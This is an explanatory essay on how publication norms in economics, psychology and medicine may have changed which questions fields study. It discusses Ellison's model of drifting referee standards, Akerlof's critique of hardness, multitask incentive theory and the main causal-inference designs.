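# How Changes in Publication Norms Altered Which Questions Fields Study

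## What is a publication norm, and how could it change what a field studies?

Every academic field has publication norms, which are expectations about what a paper must do before a respected journal or conference will accept it, and these norms change over time. Economists now look for a convincing argument that a measured relation is cause and effect, where an earlier generation often settled for a statistical model. Many psychologists publicly record their hypotheses before they see any data. Such reforms are meant to make results more trustworthy, but a persistent complaint is that they lead researchers to ask worse questions. In the best-known version, which comes from economics, critics say that researchers looking for clean designs "seek good answers instead of good questions". Angrist and Pischke (2010), in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, repeated the charge and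 replied that it "worries us little", but in a 2021 poll of leading economists, the Kent Clark Center's *Natural Experiments in Labor Economics and Beyond*, a majority sided with the critics.

The complaint combines a claim about causes (the new standard changed which questions people study) with a claim about value (the questions they gave up mattered more). Either could be true without the other. A field might change its topics because of a new standard and be better off, or it might turn to less important questions for reasons unrelated to its journals.

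### The terms

A *publication norm* is a shared expectation, written or not, about what a paper must do for a field's respected venues (journals, conferences, forums and report series) to accept it. In medicine, one such norm is that a claim about a drug's benefit should rest on a randomized trial. Many norms spread without anyone writing a rule. In *How a field fixes itself*, an essay on how economics turned to data, Clancy describes how the economist Orley Ashenfelter helped spread experiment-like methods. Ashenfelter used them in his own research, advised students who became famous for them, and began editing the field's flagship journal in 1985.

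A *rigour standard* is a publication norm about how well a claim must be supported, not how much it matters. An example is a minimum sample size for psychology experiments. A preference for surprising results is also a publication norm, but it is not a rigour standard.

A *tractable question* is one that researchers can answer with available methods to the standard a venue requires. If a training programme assigned places by lottery, whether it raised applicants' earnings is a tractable question, but whether training programmes made the whole country richer probably isn't. Better methods make more questions tractable and stricter standards make fewer tractable, so a field can gain some questions and lose others in the same decade.

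*Importance* is how much a correct answer would change understanding or decisions, and it depends on who is judging. A drug regulator may care most about a rare side effect that a biochemist finds dull. The economists whom the Kent Clark Center polled disagreed about what a "good" question was. Abhijit Banerjee asked whether people should pursue good questions that nobody can answer. Richard Schmalensee called such work "a waste of effort". Pol Antràs saw a trade-off between credibility and generality, but no "bad" questions. Schmalensee has a point about how to spend a working life, but his view makes tractability part of importance. On that view, nobody could complain that a field neglects important questions because they are hard to answer. It is better to keep the two separate, so that a question can matter a great deal even if it has no good answer yet.

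*Redirection* happens when a change in a field's publication norms changes the mix of questions the field studies. A shift among development economists from national trade policy to village-level trials would be redirection if it happened because journal editors had begun to prefer trials, but not if it happened because donors had begun to pay for them.

A rule about accepting finished papers can also affect which questions researchers choose to study. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) borrows a division from the philosophy of science between generating ideas, deciding which ones to pursue, and getting the results accepted. Reviewers apply a publication norm at the last stage, but researchers know roughly what reviewers will say and can drop a project at the pursuit stage, years before any referee would have seen it. Because projects dropped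 this way leave no rejected manuscripts, counting rejections would miss much of the effect, and the evidence has to come from what people published, where, and when.

### Four routes from a standard to a different mix of questions

**The same people switch topics.** This is the route most people have in mind, but it may be slow. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health invited applications on specified topics. It took a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to move even slightly away from existing work. Similarity to past research influenced their response far more than the size of the budget did. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th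 percentile. A standard shared by every good journal is harder to ignore than an invitation to apply. Even so, if established researchers are this hard to move with money, a new standard would probably show up first in the work of people who have not yet settled on a topic.

**Different people enter or leave.** A field can change its questions even if no researcher changes their mind. Clancy works through an example from a model by George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat, in which tenured scientists decide who else gets tenure. Suppose an unbiased judge would give tenure to 50% of candidates trained in a new approach and 30% of those trained in the old one. If judges instead raise the rate for their own camp by 30% and lower it for the other camp by 30%, old-camp judges give tenure to 39% of old-camp candidates and 35% of new-camp candidates. New-camp judges give it to 65% of new-camp candidates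 and 21% of old-camp candidates.

If a fraction p of the judges belong to the new camp, and judges are assigned at random, a new-camp candidate succeeds with probability 0.35 + 0.30p and an old-camp candidate with probability 0.39 − 0.18p. These probabilities are equal when p is one twelfth, or about 8.3%. A new approach that starts at 10% of the field therefore grows, but one that starts at 5% falls to 4.8% in the next generation and keeps falling, even though it is better by assumption. Once a new approach has taken over, the people still working in the old way become the minority at a disadvantage. As they leave, the field stops studying any questions that can only be studied in the old way.

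The model is an illustration, and its 30% is made up. There is real evidence, though, that entry into a field filters people by background. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants changing discipline face a penalty at doctoral admission, before they have any reputation to lose. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the target discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of that penalty. This favours newcomers whom insiders can vouch for, and insiders presumably vouch for people who work in a way they recognise.

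A field may keep studying a topic but ask narrower questions about it. Economists may go on writing about the minimum wage, for example, but shift from its effect on working lives over twenty years to its effect on restaurant jobs in the eighteen months after a particular law. Robert Shimer made a similar complaint in the Kent Clark Center poll, that researchers "often explore limited outcomes, e.g. only the short run". This kind of change is hard to measure because a count of papers by subject would show plenty of work on the minimum wage throughout. To detect it, someone has to read the papers, or at least code their outcomes and time spans.

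**The work seems to vanish but moves to other venues or disciplines.** The clinical case report, a write-up of one patient or a few, is an example. Nissen and Wynn (2014), in *The clinical case report*, describe how editors in the later twentieth century made room for the newer research designs behind evidence-based medicine and showed less enthusiasm for case reports. *Medical Toxicology vs. Emergency Medicine and Internal Medicine* reports that the case report's share in psychiatry journals fell from 17.4% to 2.4% over the 1980s and 1990s, and that the decline was intentional. *From Discovery to Verification*, which follows three leading general medical journals from 1992 to 2024, found a fall from 7.3% to 1.3% in *JAMA* and from 7.3% to 3.8% in *The Lancet*. The share in the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 23.0% to 25.7%, but that count includes a long-running weekly case feature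 and a series of single-page clinical images. Case reports of three or more pages fell there too, from 11.3% of articles to 4.2%.

Doctors kept writing up unusual patients, although someone who read only those journals would think they had stopped. Kidd and Hubbard (2007) launched a journal only for case reports in *Introducing Journal of Medical Case Reports*, and *How to choose the best journal for your case report* lists more than 160 such journals from 78 publishers by mid-2015. Only about 40% of them were indexed in PubMed, the main search engine for medical papers, so work that moves to new journals can still lose many of its readers. Rigour may also not have been the only motive for the change. Kidd and Hubbard blamed the pursuit of the impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, and case reports are rarely cited.

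### How to tell whether a norm did it

The first test of whether a norm redirected a field is timing. Topics should shift after the norm arrives, not before. Papers take years to write and publish, so a delay is consistent with the norm having caused the shift, but a shift that was well under way beforehand is evidence against it. The test works best when the norm has a clear start date, as when a group of journals announces a requirement. It works poorly when an expectation developed gradually over twenty years.

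The *dose* test is whether topics shifted most where the norm constrained research most. Some journals adopt a standard earlier than others, and some subfields can meet it easily while others can hardly meet it at all. If the norm redirected research, topics should shift most in the strict journals, and away from the subfields where the standard is hardest to meet.

A change in a discipline's methods is distinct from a change in its topics. The share of empirical papers in a discipline can rise because each subfield becomes more empirical or because the empirical subfields grow. Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2017), in *Economic Research Evolves*, used machine learning to sort economics papers by subfield and style, and found that the rise of empirical work took place within subfields. Even subfields with a strong theoretical tradition became more empirical, while the changing mix of subfields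 would not have favoured empirical papers. This suggests that economists changed how they worked more than which broad area they worked in. The result does not rule out redirection, because the questions studied within a subfield as broad as labour economics could narrow without changing its label.

*Destination* is where the displaced work went, and identifying it requires counts as well as shares. For example, *Clinical Research Quo Vadis?*, a survey of study designs in PubMed-indexed journals, reports that case reports fell from 49.8% of the studies in 1990–94 to 40.7% in 1995–99. Their number barely changed, from 28,821 to 28,476, so their share fell mainly because the number of other studies grew.

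None of this shows whether the abandoned questions mattered more. The best test of that uses a measure of importance that does not depend on how much people have already published on a question. Such measures are rare, but genetics has one. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger and colleagues compared the research attention that human genes receive with signs of their biological importance, such as whether disabling mutations in them do harm and whether scans of the whole genome have tied them to human traits. The most studied genes were about three to five times more likely to show such signs, so attention follows importance up to a point, but attention itself varied about thirteenfold. A later paper, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, notes that 44% of the genes a US government programme had identified as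 promising targets for Alzheimer's disease had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease.

Dunham (2018), in *Human genes*, calls this the street light effect, in which people search where searching is easiest. It is about as clear a case as there is of a field neglecting questions that matter by an outside measure. Publication norms may have little to do with it, since *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* attributes the neglect to research habits that predate the completion of the Human Genome Project in 2003. A field can therefore badly neglect important questions without having been redirected away from them.

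### Rival explanations

Cheaper data and computing are probably the most serious rival explanation for changes in what a field studies. Currie, Kleven and Zwiers point out that forty years of huge innovation in computing and available data made it commonplace for economists to process millions of administrative records. Researchers can then study questions they could not afford to study before. Ting and colleagues similarly worry that using AI may shift astronomers' sense of what is worth pursuing towards whatever AI makes easy. Cheaper computing can also produce the publication norm itself, because reviewers rarely insist on an analysis that nobody can afford to run. But it also reaches journals and fields that kept their old standards, which helps to separate its effect from the norm's.

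Competition for jobs could also change which questions a field studies. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026) sets out the argument that researchers with longer publication lists win more funding and are more likely to stay in academia, so habits that yield more papers spread whether or not they yield better science. This would push researchers towards quick, safe questions under any publication norm. But it would also push them towards weaker methods, so it cannot fully explain cases where rigour rose while questions became narrower.

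Fashion, including fashion that has become habit, can also shape what a field studies. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* describes how researchers build tools and annotations for a gene that has become easy to work with, making it even easier for the next laboratory to study. A topic can grow this way for decades with no change in what journals accept.

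Finally, if Myers is right, funding influences scientists less than one might think, but it determines what they can afford to attempt. In Clancy's account, randomized trials in poor countries came in two waves. Governments paid for most of the first, from the 1960s to the 1980s, and ran multi-year evaluations of big projects. International charities and philanthropists paid for much of the second, whose trials tended to be shorter and smaller. Both waves used the same method, so a stricter standard of proof cannot by itself explain why the questions became smaller.

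### A trend that any single field has to beat

Research as a whole has also been changing, and in any one field that change could be mistaken for redirection. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, estimate that papers whose main contribution is a new method rose from roughly 20% of published research in 1980 to 40% in 2019. They trained a simple statistical classifier on the titles and abstracts of the 180,454 papers in ten pairs of journals, each pair matching a methods journal with a general journal of similar scope and standing. The classifier labelled 93.9% of papers correctly. They then applied it to 3,117,335 papers from Web of Science, a large index of journals, at five levels of citation from the top 1% to the bottom 1%. The share of methods papers rose at every level of citation and in every broad discipline they examined.

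Among the most cited papers, the share of methods papers grew by 0.11 percentage points a year at first, then by 3.42 points a year between 1988 and 1991. Krauss and colleagues attributed the faster growth to personal computers, large datasets and more exchange between disciplines. They did not list publication norms as a cause, and they did not test the causes they listed against each other. A change in how Web of Science recorded papers in those years could also have produced a similar jump. The later growth also appears in Scopus, their second database, but Scopus has full coverage only from the mid-1990s, so it cannot be used to confirm a jump around 1990. In addition, a paper counted as "correctly" classified if its label matched the type of journal it appeared in, which is a rough guide to what the paper contributes.

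The doubling over four decades seems better supported than the date of the break. It averages about half a percentage point a year across fields with very different rules about what to publish. If a field's papers focus more on method after its journals tighten their rules, that alone doesn't show that the rules caused the change, because papers in nearly every field came to focus more on method. To suggest that the rules mattered, the field would have to have changed faster than others, at a different time, or most in the journals that tightened most. The comparison is less direct for economics, political science and psychology, because Krauss and colleagues left out the social sciences.

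## Why would reviewers come to reward rigour over importance?

An economist who spends six more months checking a result cannot spend those months looking for a better question. How researchers divide their time depends on what they expect reviewers to want, and reviewers' standards can change without anyone deciding to change them. In *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing*, Ellison (2002) built a model of how this could happen.

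### Two kinds of quality

In the model, *q* is the importance of a paper's main idea, which Ellison describes as roughly what he would take from the paper to teach a graduate class. The other dimension, *r*, is everything else that makes a paper better, including more general results, extra checks on whether a finding holds up, extensions, clearer writing, and a fuller account of earlier work. Early work on a paper determines *q*, and revisions can raise only *r*.

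Each researcher has a fixed amount of time and writes one paper for the field's one journal. She chooses how long to spend on the idea, and that choice plus some luck determines q. Referees then judge q and tell her how much r the paper needs. She puts some or all of her remaining time into revisions, again with some luck in the result, and the editor accepts the best papers until the journal is full. Everyone agrees that a paper deserves publication if

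αq + (1 − α)r ≥ z

where z is the bar and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the idea. A low α need not mean that referees find ideas dull. A referee may think that a paper with a great idea and rough execution is better than what the journal usually prints, and still reject it, because a good idea doesn't excuse the author from work that everyone else had to do.

Suppose paper A has a big idea, roughly executed (q = 9, r = 3), and paper B has a modest idea, thoroughly worked out (q = 4, r = 8). The bar is z = 6.

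| Weight on the idea (α) | Score of paper A | Score of paper B | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 5.2 | A only |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | both, just |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 6.8 | B only |

The papers are the same in every row. The weight also determines how much work referees demand. At α = 0.3, A's author can still get in by raising r from 3 to about 4.7. At α = 0.7, B's author would have to raise r from 8 to about 10.7, and if r only goes up to 10, no revision can save the paper. Authors know all this when they decide how long to look for an idea, so a low α leads them to write more papers like B in the first place. (The bar stays at 6 here to keep the arithmetic simple. In the model it moves with α so that the journal always fills.)

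Ellison works through a case in which the journal has room for 30% of papers and α is 0.5. Researchers spend about 83% of their time on the idea, and its quality, q, falls between 0 and 0.83. Authors whose q is below 0.48 give up. Those between 0.48 and 0.68 revise as hard as they can and sometimes get in, while those above 0.68 do only what the referees ask and always get in. The papers that narrowly miss therefore have weaker ideas than the published ones but, on average, more polish, and the model's later results depend on this difference.

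### Why the weight can settle anywhere, and why it slips

For any α from 0 to 1, exactly one acceptance bar fills the journal, and with that bar in place the norm sustains itself. Authors spend their time on whichever referees care about more, ideas or polish, and an author who ignores the norm only hurts her own chances. The editor moves the bar up or down until the issue is full. Nothing in the model moves a field towards the α that its members would choose if they discussed it.

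Ellison then lets referees learn the norm from the revisions that other referees demand of them and from which papers the editor accepts. If they judge their own work accurately, a shared norm doesn't change. But if they slightly overrate their own papers, they also overrate the standard that referees made them reach, so when they referee, they hold others to a standard slightly higher than the real one. Too few papers now meet that standard to fill the journal, so the editor accepts some that the referees thought fell short.

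These surprise acceptances are papers with middling ideas whose authors revised as hard as they could and still fell just short of what the referees asked for. Authors with excellent ideas met the referees' demands, so their acceptance was expected. When referees see the near misses in print, they correctly conclude that the bar is lower than they thought. They also wrongly conclude that polish counts for more than they thought, but this becomes true once they all start refereeing that way. α falls a little, the referees still overrate their own work, and the same thing happens in the next round.

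α falls slowly, taking about 200 rounds to drop from 0.8 to 0.4 in a simulation with a small bias. With the same settings, it stops falling at about 0.34, well before ideas stop counting. By that point no idea is good enough to guarantee acceptance, so authors with excellent ideas revise as hard as everyone else, and some of their papers are narrowly rejected too. Surprise acceptances no longer come mainly from papers with weaker ideas, so referees learn from them only that the bar is too high.

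At an early presentation, the economist Robert Barro asked whether Ellison really meant to explain a thirty-year trend by saying that the profession had been out of equilibrium the whole time, and Ellison did mean that. His argument doesn't depend on overconfidence, since anything that keeps referees slightly too demanding has the same effect, such as padding a list of requests to impress the editor. But he accepts that the model is fragile. Many small changes to it would leave only one stable α, and then a slight bias would hardly matter. The model shows that a field could slide towards polish for no good reason, but it doesn't show that any field has done so.

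### What the journals' records show

Papers did change in the way a rise in r would suggest. The average article grew from 14.8 pages in 1975 to 31.1 in 1999 in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, and from 15.5 to 36.7 in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Reference lists in economics roughly doubled. Articles lengthened in almost every discipline Ellison looked at, though less in the natural sciences; those in the biology journal *Cell* grew from 9.1 pages to 11.5. The average time from first submission to final revision rose from 9.3 months to 26.3 at *Econometrica*, and from 10.4 to 21.0 at the *Journal of the ACM*, a computer science journal.

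In *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process*, Ellison (2002) found, from data on more than 5,000 papers, that acceptance at most top economics journals took 12 to 18 months longer than thirty years before, mainly because journals asked for more revisions. In 1959, *Econometrica* sent out 45 acceptance letters and returned only four papers for revision. By 2000, its authors revised their papers about twice before acceptance.

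He then tried to explain the slowdown by ordinary causes. Longer papers accounted for about two months of it, co-authorship for a week or two, and tougher competition for space for three or four months, which left well over half unexplained. The editors had not planned the slowdown. Most seemed unaware of how much had changed, and in their 1981 report the editors of the *Journal of Political Economy* called the delays "a most unsatisfactory trend". All of this fits a norm that drifted, as does the variation between neighbouring specialities. Papers on general equilibrium theory took 27.9 months on average and papers on welfare economics 16.9, though both fields are branches of mathematical theory.

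However, the most direct test did not support the idea that α had fallen. If journals were giving ideas less weight, papers with important ideas should have been losing their advantage in review. Ellison used later citations as a rough measure of q. In each decade, more cited papers got through review faster, which suggests that journals do let a good idea make up for some missing polish. A paper with about 2.7 times the citations spent 22 fewer days in review in the 1970s and 41 fewer in the 1990s. The average review had grown from 300 days to 660, so the reduction was about 7% in the earlier decade and 6% in the later one, which is roughly flat. The test is weak, though, because citations counted in 2000 are a poorer guide to a paper from 1997 than to one from 1970.

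The slowdown has since levelled off. Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022), in *Publishing Economics*, found that papers published in five leading economics journals in 2012–13 took more than two years on average to be accepted, compared with slightly more than one year at three political science and psychology journals and six months at two general science journals. The economics figure had barely changed by 2020. The model's stopping point would produce such a plateau, but so would authors and editors running out of patience.

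The evidence is mixed on whether all this revising is wasted effort. Hadavand and colleagues found that, among 241 papers from three top economics journals, those that went through a third round of review were cited more than those accepted after two, though the difference was not quite statistically significant once they accounted for differences between journals. Editors may also have granted extra rounds to papers they already liked. Since 2007, the journal *Economic Inquiry* has let authors choose a fast track, on which it accepts or rejects a paper without asking for major changes. Fast-track papers were cited more than the others. Better-known authors were more likely to choose the fast track, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for authors' earlier citations.

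Another problem is that the model explains why papers grew longer better than it explains why anyone would drop a question. Ellison lets readers interpret q and r however they like, as long as authors can improve r after q is settled. Robustness checks fit that definition of r. A clean causal design mostly doesn't, because a referee cannot ask an author to base a finished study on a lottery that was never held. Preregistration doesn't fit either, because it has to come before the data. Researchers have to meet these two standards when choosing the project, so by the model's own rule the standards resemble q more than r.

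### Hardness as a reason not to start

Akerlof (2020), in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, directly examined how researchers choose projects. He starts from the same two dimensions but replaces r with "hardness". Researchers choose among feasible projects that vary in hardness and importance. If the profession rewards hardness too much, they pick harder and less important projects than they otherwise would, and economics ignores important problems that do not suit hard methods. These are the "sins of omission" of the title. In the earlier example, Ellison's author has a big idea and has to polish it, while Akerlof's author never starts paper A because of how referees would receive it.

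"Hard" can mean precise or merely difficult. Precision helps a reader judge whether a claim is true, while difficulty is mostly evidence about the author. Still, reviewers in some fields, such as theoretical computer science, have treated difficulty as a merit in itself.

Akerlof gives three reasons for the bias. First, economists take pride in their discipline ranking above the softer social sciences for rigour. Second, people seeking promotion need to demonstrate ability, and hard research is a good way to do so. Third, the profession attracts people who enjoy hardness and puts off people who don't. This third reason makes the bias self-reinforcing, because biased rewards produce a profession that values hardness for its own sake, and that profession then makes the rewards even more biased. Akerlof and Michaillat's tenure model has a similar loop, in which judges favour candidates trained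 as they were.

In *Sins of Omission*, the slides of a talk in Edinburgh, Akerlof (2017) gave motivation as an example of what economists have omitted. Economists usually assume that people maximise utility and firms maximise profit. Akerlof thinks people act on the stories they tell themselves when they make a decision, which allows a much wider range of motives than economists assume in advance. He blamed the omission on a mistaken view of scientific method, in which economics consists of simple models and statistical analysis and anything else falls outside the field.

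The example is plausible but hard to interpret as evidence. Economists may have neglected stories because their journals were biased, or because nobody had found a way to learn much from studying them, and either would leave the same gap in research. Akerlof recommends much more tolerance in what journals publish and departments promote, which would help test these explanations. If economists then produced good work on the missing subjects, it would be difficult to argue that the subjects had been the problem.

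### Paying for what can be measured

In the Edinburgh slides, Akerlof called the bias a "multi-tasking problem", a term from the theory of employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied employees who have several tasks, or one task with several aspects, some of which the employer can measure much better than others.

Their running example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. Rewarding test scores could also encourage cheating. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

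The reasoning is simple in the case Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on, where effort costs the employee the same whichever task it goes to. Say she spends *m* hours on a task the employer can measure and *u* hours on one he cannot, and he pays a fixed wage plus a bonus *b* for each measured hour. Leaving aside luck and risk, she chooses her hours to make

b × m − C(m + u)

as large as possible, where C is what the effort costs her. An hour moved from u to m costs her nothing extra and earns her b. So if the bonus is above zero, however small, she stops doing the unmeasured task. With no bonus at all she has no reason to prefer either task and can divide her time as the employer asks. Real people are less extreme, but the general result survives in a milder form: the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be on any other task that competes with it for attention. Sometimes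 the best contract is a plain fixed wage, provided the employee will do some work without a bonus.

If rigour is like pupils' test scores and importance is like their curiosity, journals that reward rigour more precisely will get less important research, even if every editor wants both. This explains how a bias could survive in a profession full of people who dislike it, which Akerlof's account of status leaves open. The explanation assumes that reviewers can judge rigour better than importance. That seems likely when the standard is a checklist, but less obvious for a contested statistical assumption, where two good referees may disagree as sharply as they would about the question's importance.

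Ellison's model doesn't need that premise. His referees judge q perfectly and α slides anyway.

In their work on contract theory, Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer who can divide the work should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and pay a strong bonus only to the first. The bonus does damage when one person has to do both kinds of task. Most journals ask a single paper both to explore a new question and to test the answer, but a field could give these jobs to different researchers and judge the two groups by different standards.

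### When avoiding a big question is sensible

A bad answer to an important question may be worth nothing. In *Identification versus Importance* (2008), a blog discussion of the complaint that economics puts rigour ahead of importance, one commenter objected that anybody can tackle the big issues by being lax about causal identification, and that nobody should call the result proper research.

Ellison's formula adds q to r, so a big enough idea can make up for weak support. If, as this objection holds, rigour is what gives readers a reason to believe the answer, it makes more sense to multiply the two. Paper A then scores 9 × 3 = 27 and paper B scores 4 × 8 = 32, so B is the better paper and a journal that chose it would not be biased against ideas.

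Wrong answers can also do harm. Suppose a correct answer to a big question is worth 100, a wrong answer that people act on does 100 worth of harm, and researchers using the available methods get it right 55% of the time. The study is worth 55 − 45 = 10 on average. A small question, where the benefit and harm are each 20 and researchers can get it right 95% of the time, is worth 19 − 1 = 18, so a sensible researcher picks the small one. If readers knew to ignore shaky results, so that wrong answers did no harm, the big question would be worth 55 and the small one 19.

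Much of the disagreement about rigour seems to come from different assumptions about who will read a paper and how they will use it. Someone who pictures a doctor reading it will want a higher standard of proof than someone who pictures a colleague doubting it and trying to do better. Ellison imagines economists publishing papers exactly as submitted and leaving readers to argue about the defects, and he sees no reason why economists with ordinary preferences could not have adopted that norm. It also matters whether weak studies share the same weakness, because ten rough studies may together settle a question if their errors are unrelated, but not if they all make the same doubtful assumption.

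This defence is limited because choosing paper B to get a job is sensible for a researcher's career, but it is sensible for the field only if reviewers' weights roughly match what readers need. Nothing in Ellison's model makes them match. The starting weight may also have been wrong, and a field that once accepted big claims on thin support could gain from a fall in α, at least for a while. Ellison states explicitly that his model can't determine whether the change did good or harm, because it doesn't include anyone's preferences about q and r.

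The increase in r may also just reflect cheaper computing. Ellison reasoned that if cheaper computing had caused the slowdown, it should have affected empirical papers more than theoretical ones, since statistical software helps only with empirical work. He found no such difference within journals, though he considered the test weak.

### Telling the theories apart

These accounts can all explain why rigour rises and big questions become rarer in a field, so observing that pattern does not favour any of them. However, they differ in some other predictions that a researcher could check.

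If norms drift as Ellison describes, a temporary shock should have a permanent effect. An editor who loves revisions and serves for four years would change what authors expect, and they would demand more revisions as referees even after the editor had gone. If the demand for revisions instead depends on whether they are worth the effort, it should return to its old level. Ellison also suggests comparing the reports that referees write with those they have received as authors. Researchers who try this will need a better measure of how demanding a journal is than its speed. When new editors at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* cut the average time to acceptance from 22.0 months in 1990 to 13.4 in 1995, the average number of revisions rose from 1.7 to 2.2.

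What scholars do after getting tenure helps distinguish two of the explanations for a bias towards hardness. A professor with a permanent job has something close to the fixed wage that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. If the bias arises because journals and committees reward what they can measure, scholars should move towards bigger and softer questions once they have tenure. If it arises because the profession recruits people who like hardness, as Akerlof suggests, they should carry on much as before. But old habits and expertise would also keep them working on similar questions, which complicates the comparison.

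A journal could also test the multitasking argument by asking people who would use the research, such as officials or doctors, to rate how much each submission's answer matters. If reviewers have been neglecting importance because they cannot judge it, the ratings should change what the journal accepts, and later what authors submit. In Ellison's model the ratings should change nothing, because referees can already see a paper's importance, q.

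If researchers are making a sensible trade, they should return to a big question soon after somebody finds a credible way to answer it. The questions they gave up should also tend to be ones whose old answers proved unreliable. Akerlof's account implies instead that economists abandon some questions that softer methods were answering quite well, and are slow to return to them because the people who cared about them have left.

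None of these tests would show that the lost questions were worth more than the ones that replaced them. α is a weight in a model, and nobody has observed it directly. Akerlof is making a judgement when he calls a neglected topic important, and a survey of economists would add more judgements without settling who is right.

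## How did economics come to demand clean causal evidence, and how far did the demand spread?

Economists had a good reason to want better causal evidence, whereas in Ellison's model a standard can rise without one. Until the 1980s, two competent economists could reach opposite conclusions from the same data by making different but equally defensible choices.

### What was wrong with the old evidence

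The usual method was regression, which estimates how two things, such as executions and murders, move together after adjusting for other measured differences between places, such as income. The economist chooses which differences to adjust for. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) described colleagues fitting perhaps thousands of models and reporting the one or few they liked. As a result, he wrote, "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analyses seriously".

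Leamer's example used murder rates in 44 US states in 1950. A simple regression implied that each execution prevented 13 murders. Leamer then calculated how much that estimate could change if economists with different beliefs chose which adjustments to keep. Someone convinced that murderers weigh risks and benefits could get estimates from 10 to 16 murders prevented. Someone who blamed murder on poverty could get estimates from 26 murders prevented to 12 extra murders caused. Angrist and Pischke recount that the US Supreme Court cited a similar regression study, by the economist Isaac Ehrlich, in its 1976 decision reinstating the death penalty.

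Leamer wanted economists to report how much their answers changed when their assumptions did. This shows when an answer is fragile but doesn't provide a better one. Collecting more data doesn't either, and he compared it to measuring the width of a coin by giving rulers to one room of volunteers after another when you need a micrometer.

Three years later, LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, tested the standard methods against the result of a randomised experiment. In the mid-1970s, a US programme called National Supported Work offered temporary jobs to disadvantaged people chosen at random from qualified applicants. Comparing the men who got a place with those who didn't showed that the programme raised their later earnings by $886 a year. LaLonde then replaced the men who had missed out with comparison groups from national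 surveys and adjusted for differences, as an economist without an experiment would have done.

Before any adjustment, the trainees earned $15,578 less than the average male head of household, a gap nobody would have attributed to the programme. After LaLonde adjusted for everything the surveys had measured, the estimates still ranged from a loss of $1,228 to a gain of $1,466, depending on the comparison group. These figures were imprecise, so chance explains part of the spread. One result for women is harder to dismiss, because the comparison group closely resembled the trainees in background and previous earnings and passed the usual statistical checks. The estimate was still roughly three and a half times the experimental result, and without the experiment an economist could not have known that it was about $2,100 too high.

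### Three ways to find a fair comparison

Economists concluded that they should start from how people came to be affected by a policy, rather than try to repair a bad comparison afterwards. They call this *causal identification*, which means showing that one thing causes another by an argument about how the supposed cause came to vary. A *design-based study* bases its causal claim mainly on an experiment, or a situation that resembles one, rather than on a statistical model. Besides real experiments, economists rely mostly on three designs.

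*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a group that a policy affected with the change in a group that it didn't. In April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept the old rate. Card and Krueger (1993), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the rise. Card and Krueger's data give these averages for workers per restaurant, counted as full-time equivalents:

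| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.1 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

0.6 − (−2.1) = 2.7 workers per restaurant

That is a gain of about 13%, where many economists would have predicted a loss. Simpler comparisons of the same four numbers give different answers. The change in New Jersey alone was a gain of 0.6 workers per restaurant, and after the rise its restaurants averaged 0.2 fewer workers than Pennsylvania's.

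Most of the 2.7 comes from jobs lost in Pennsylvania. The estimate is right only if New Jersey would have lost just as many without the new law, so it would be wrong if something local had hurt Pennsylvania's restaurants. Card and Krueger found that New Jersey restaurants that already paid more than the new minimum had the same employment growth as those in Pennsylvania, which suggests that the two states were on similar paths. A longer record allows a better check. Angrist and Pischke point to a graph of homicide rates in the United States and Canada over half a century. The two lines move roughly in parallel even though the United States stopped executions and later resumed them, so the death penalty probably had no large effect on murder, although the graph would not show a small one.

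An *instrumental variable* is something that changes people's exposure to a supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Soldiers differ from civilians in many ways, so comparing their earnings does not reliably show how military service affects earnings. During the Vietnam War, however, the United States used a lottery to help decide whom to draft, and Angrist used men's lottery numbers as an instrument. Suppose, with invented figures, that men with unlucky numbers were 10 percentage points more likely to serve and later earned $200 a year less on average. If the number affected earnings only through service, the whole $200 must come from the extra 10% of men who served. They therefore lost an average of $200 ÷ 0.10, or $2,000 a year each. The reasoning fails if unlucky numbers affected earnings in some other way, for example by encouraging men to stay at university to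 avoid the draft.

Some instruments require stronger assumptions than a lottery does. To study whether good political institutions make countries richer, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used the death rates of European settlers in different colonies. Europeans settled where they could survive, and they tended to set up stronger property rights there. To accept the estimate, a reader has to believe that whatever killed the settlers affects incomes today only through institutions. Another economist questioned the mortality data.

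*Regression discontinuity* uses a rule with a cutoff. Schools often put struggling children in smaller classes, so a plain comparison can make small classes look harmful. Israeli schools cap classes at 40, so a year group of 39 usually stays together and one of 41 usually splits in two. The families in both should be much alike, so if test scores jump at the cutoff, smaller classes are the likely reason. Angrist and Lavy did find a marked improvement. The method failed in Chile, where the cutoffs fall at multiples of 45. Families on either side differed considerably, probably because Chile's mostly private schools gave wealthier parents the chance and the incentive to choose schools just past a cutoff.

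### How the designs became an expectation

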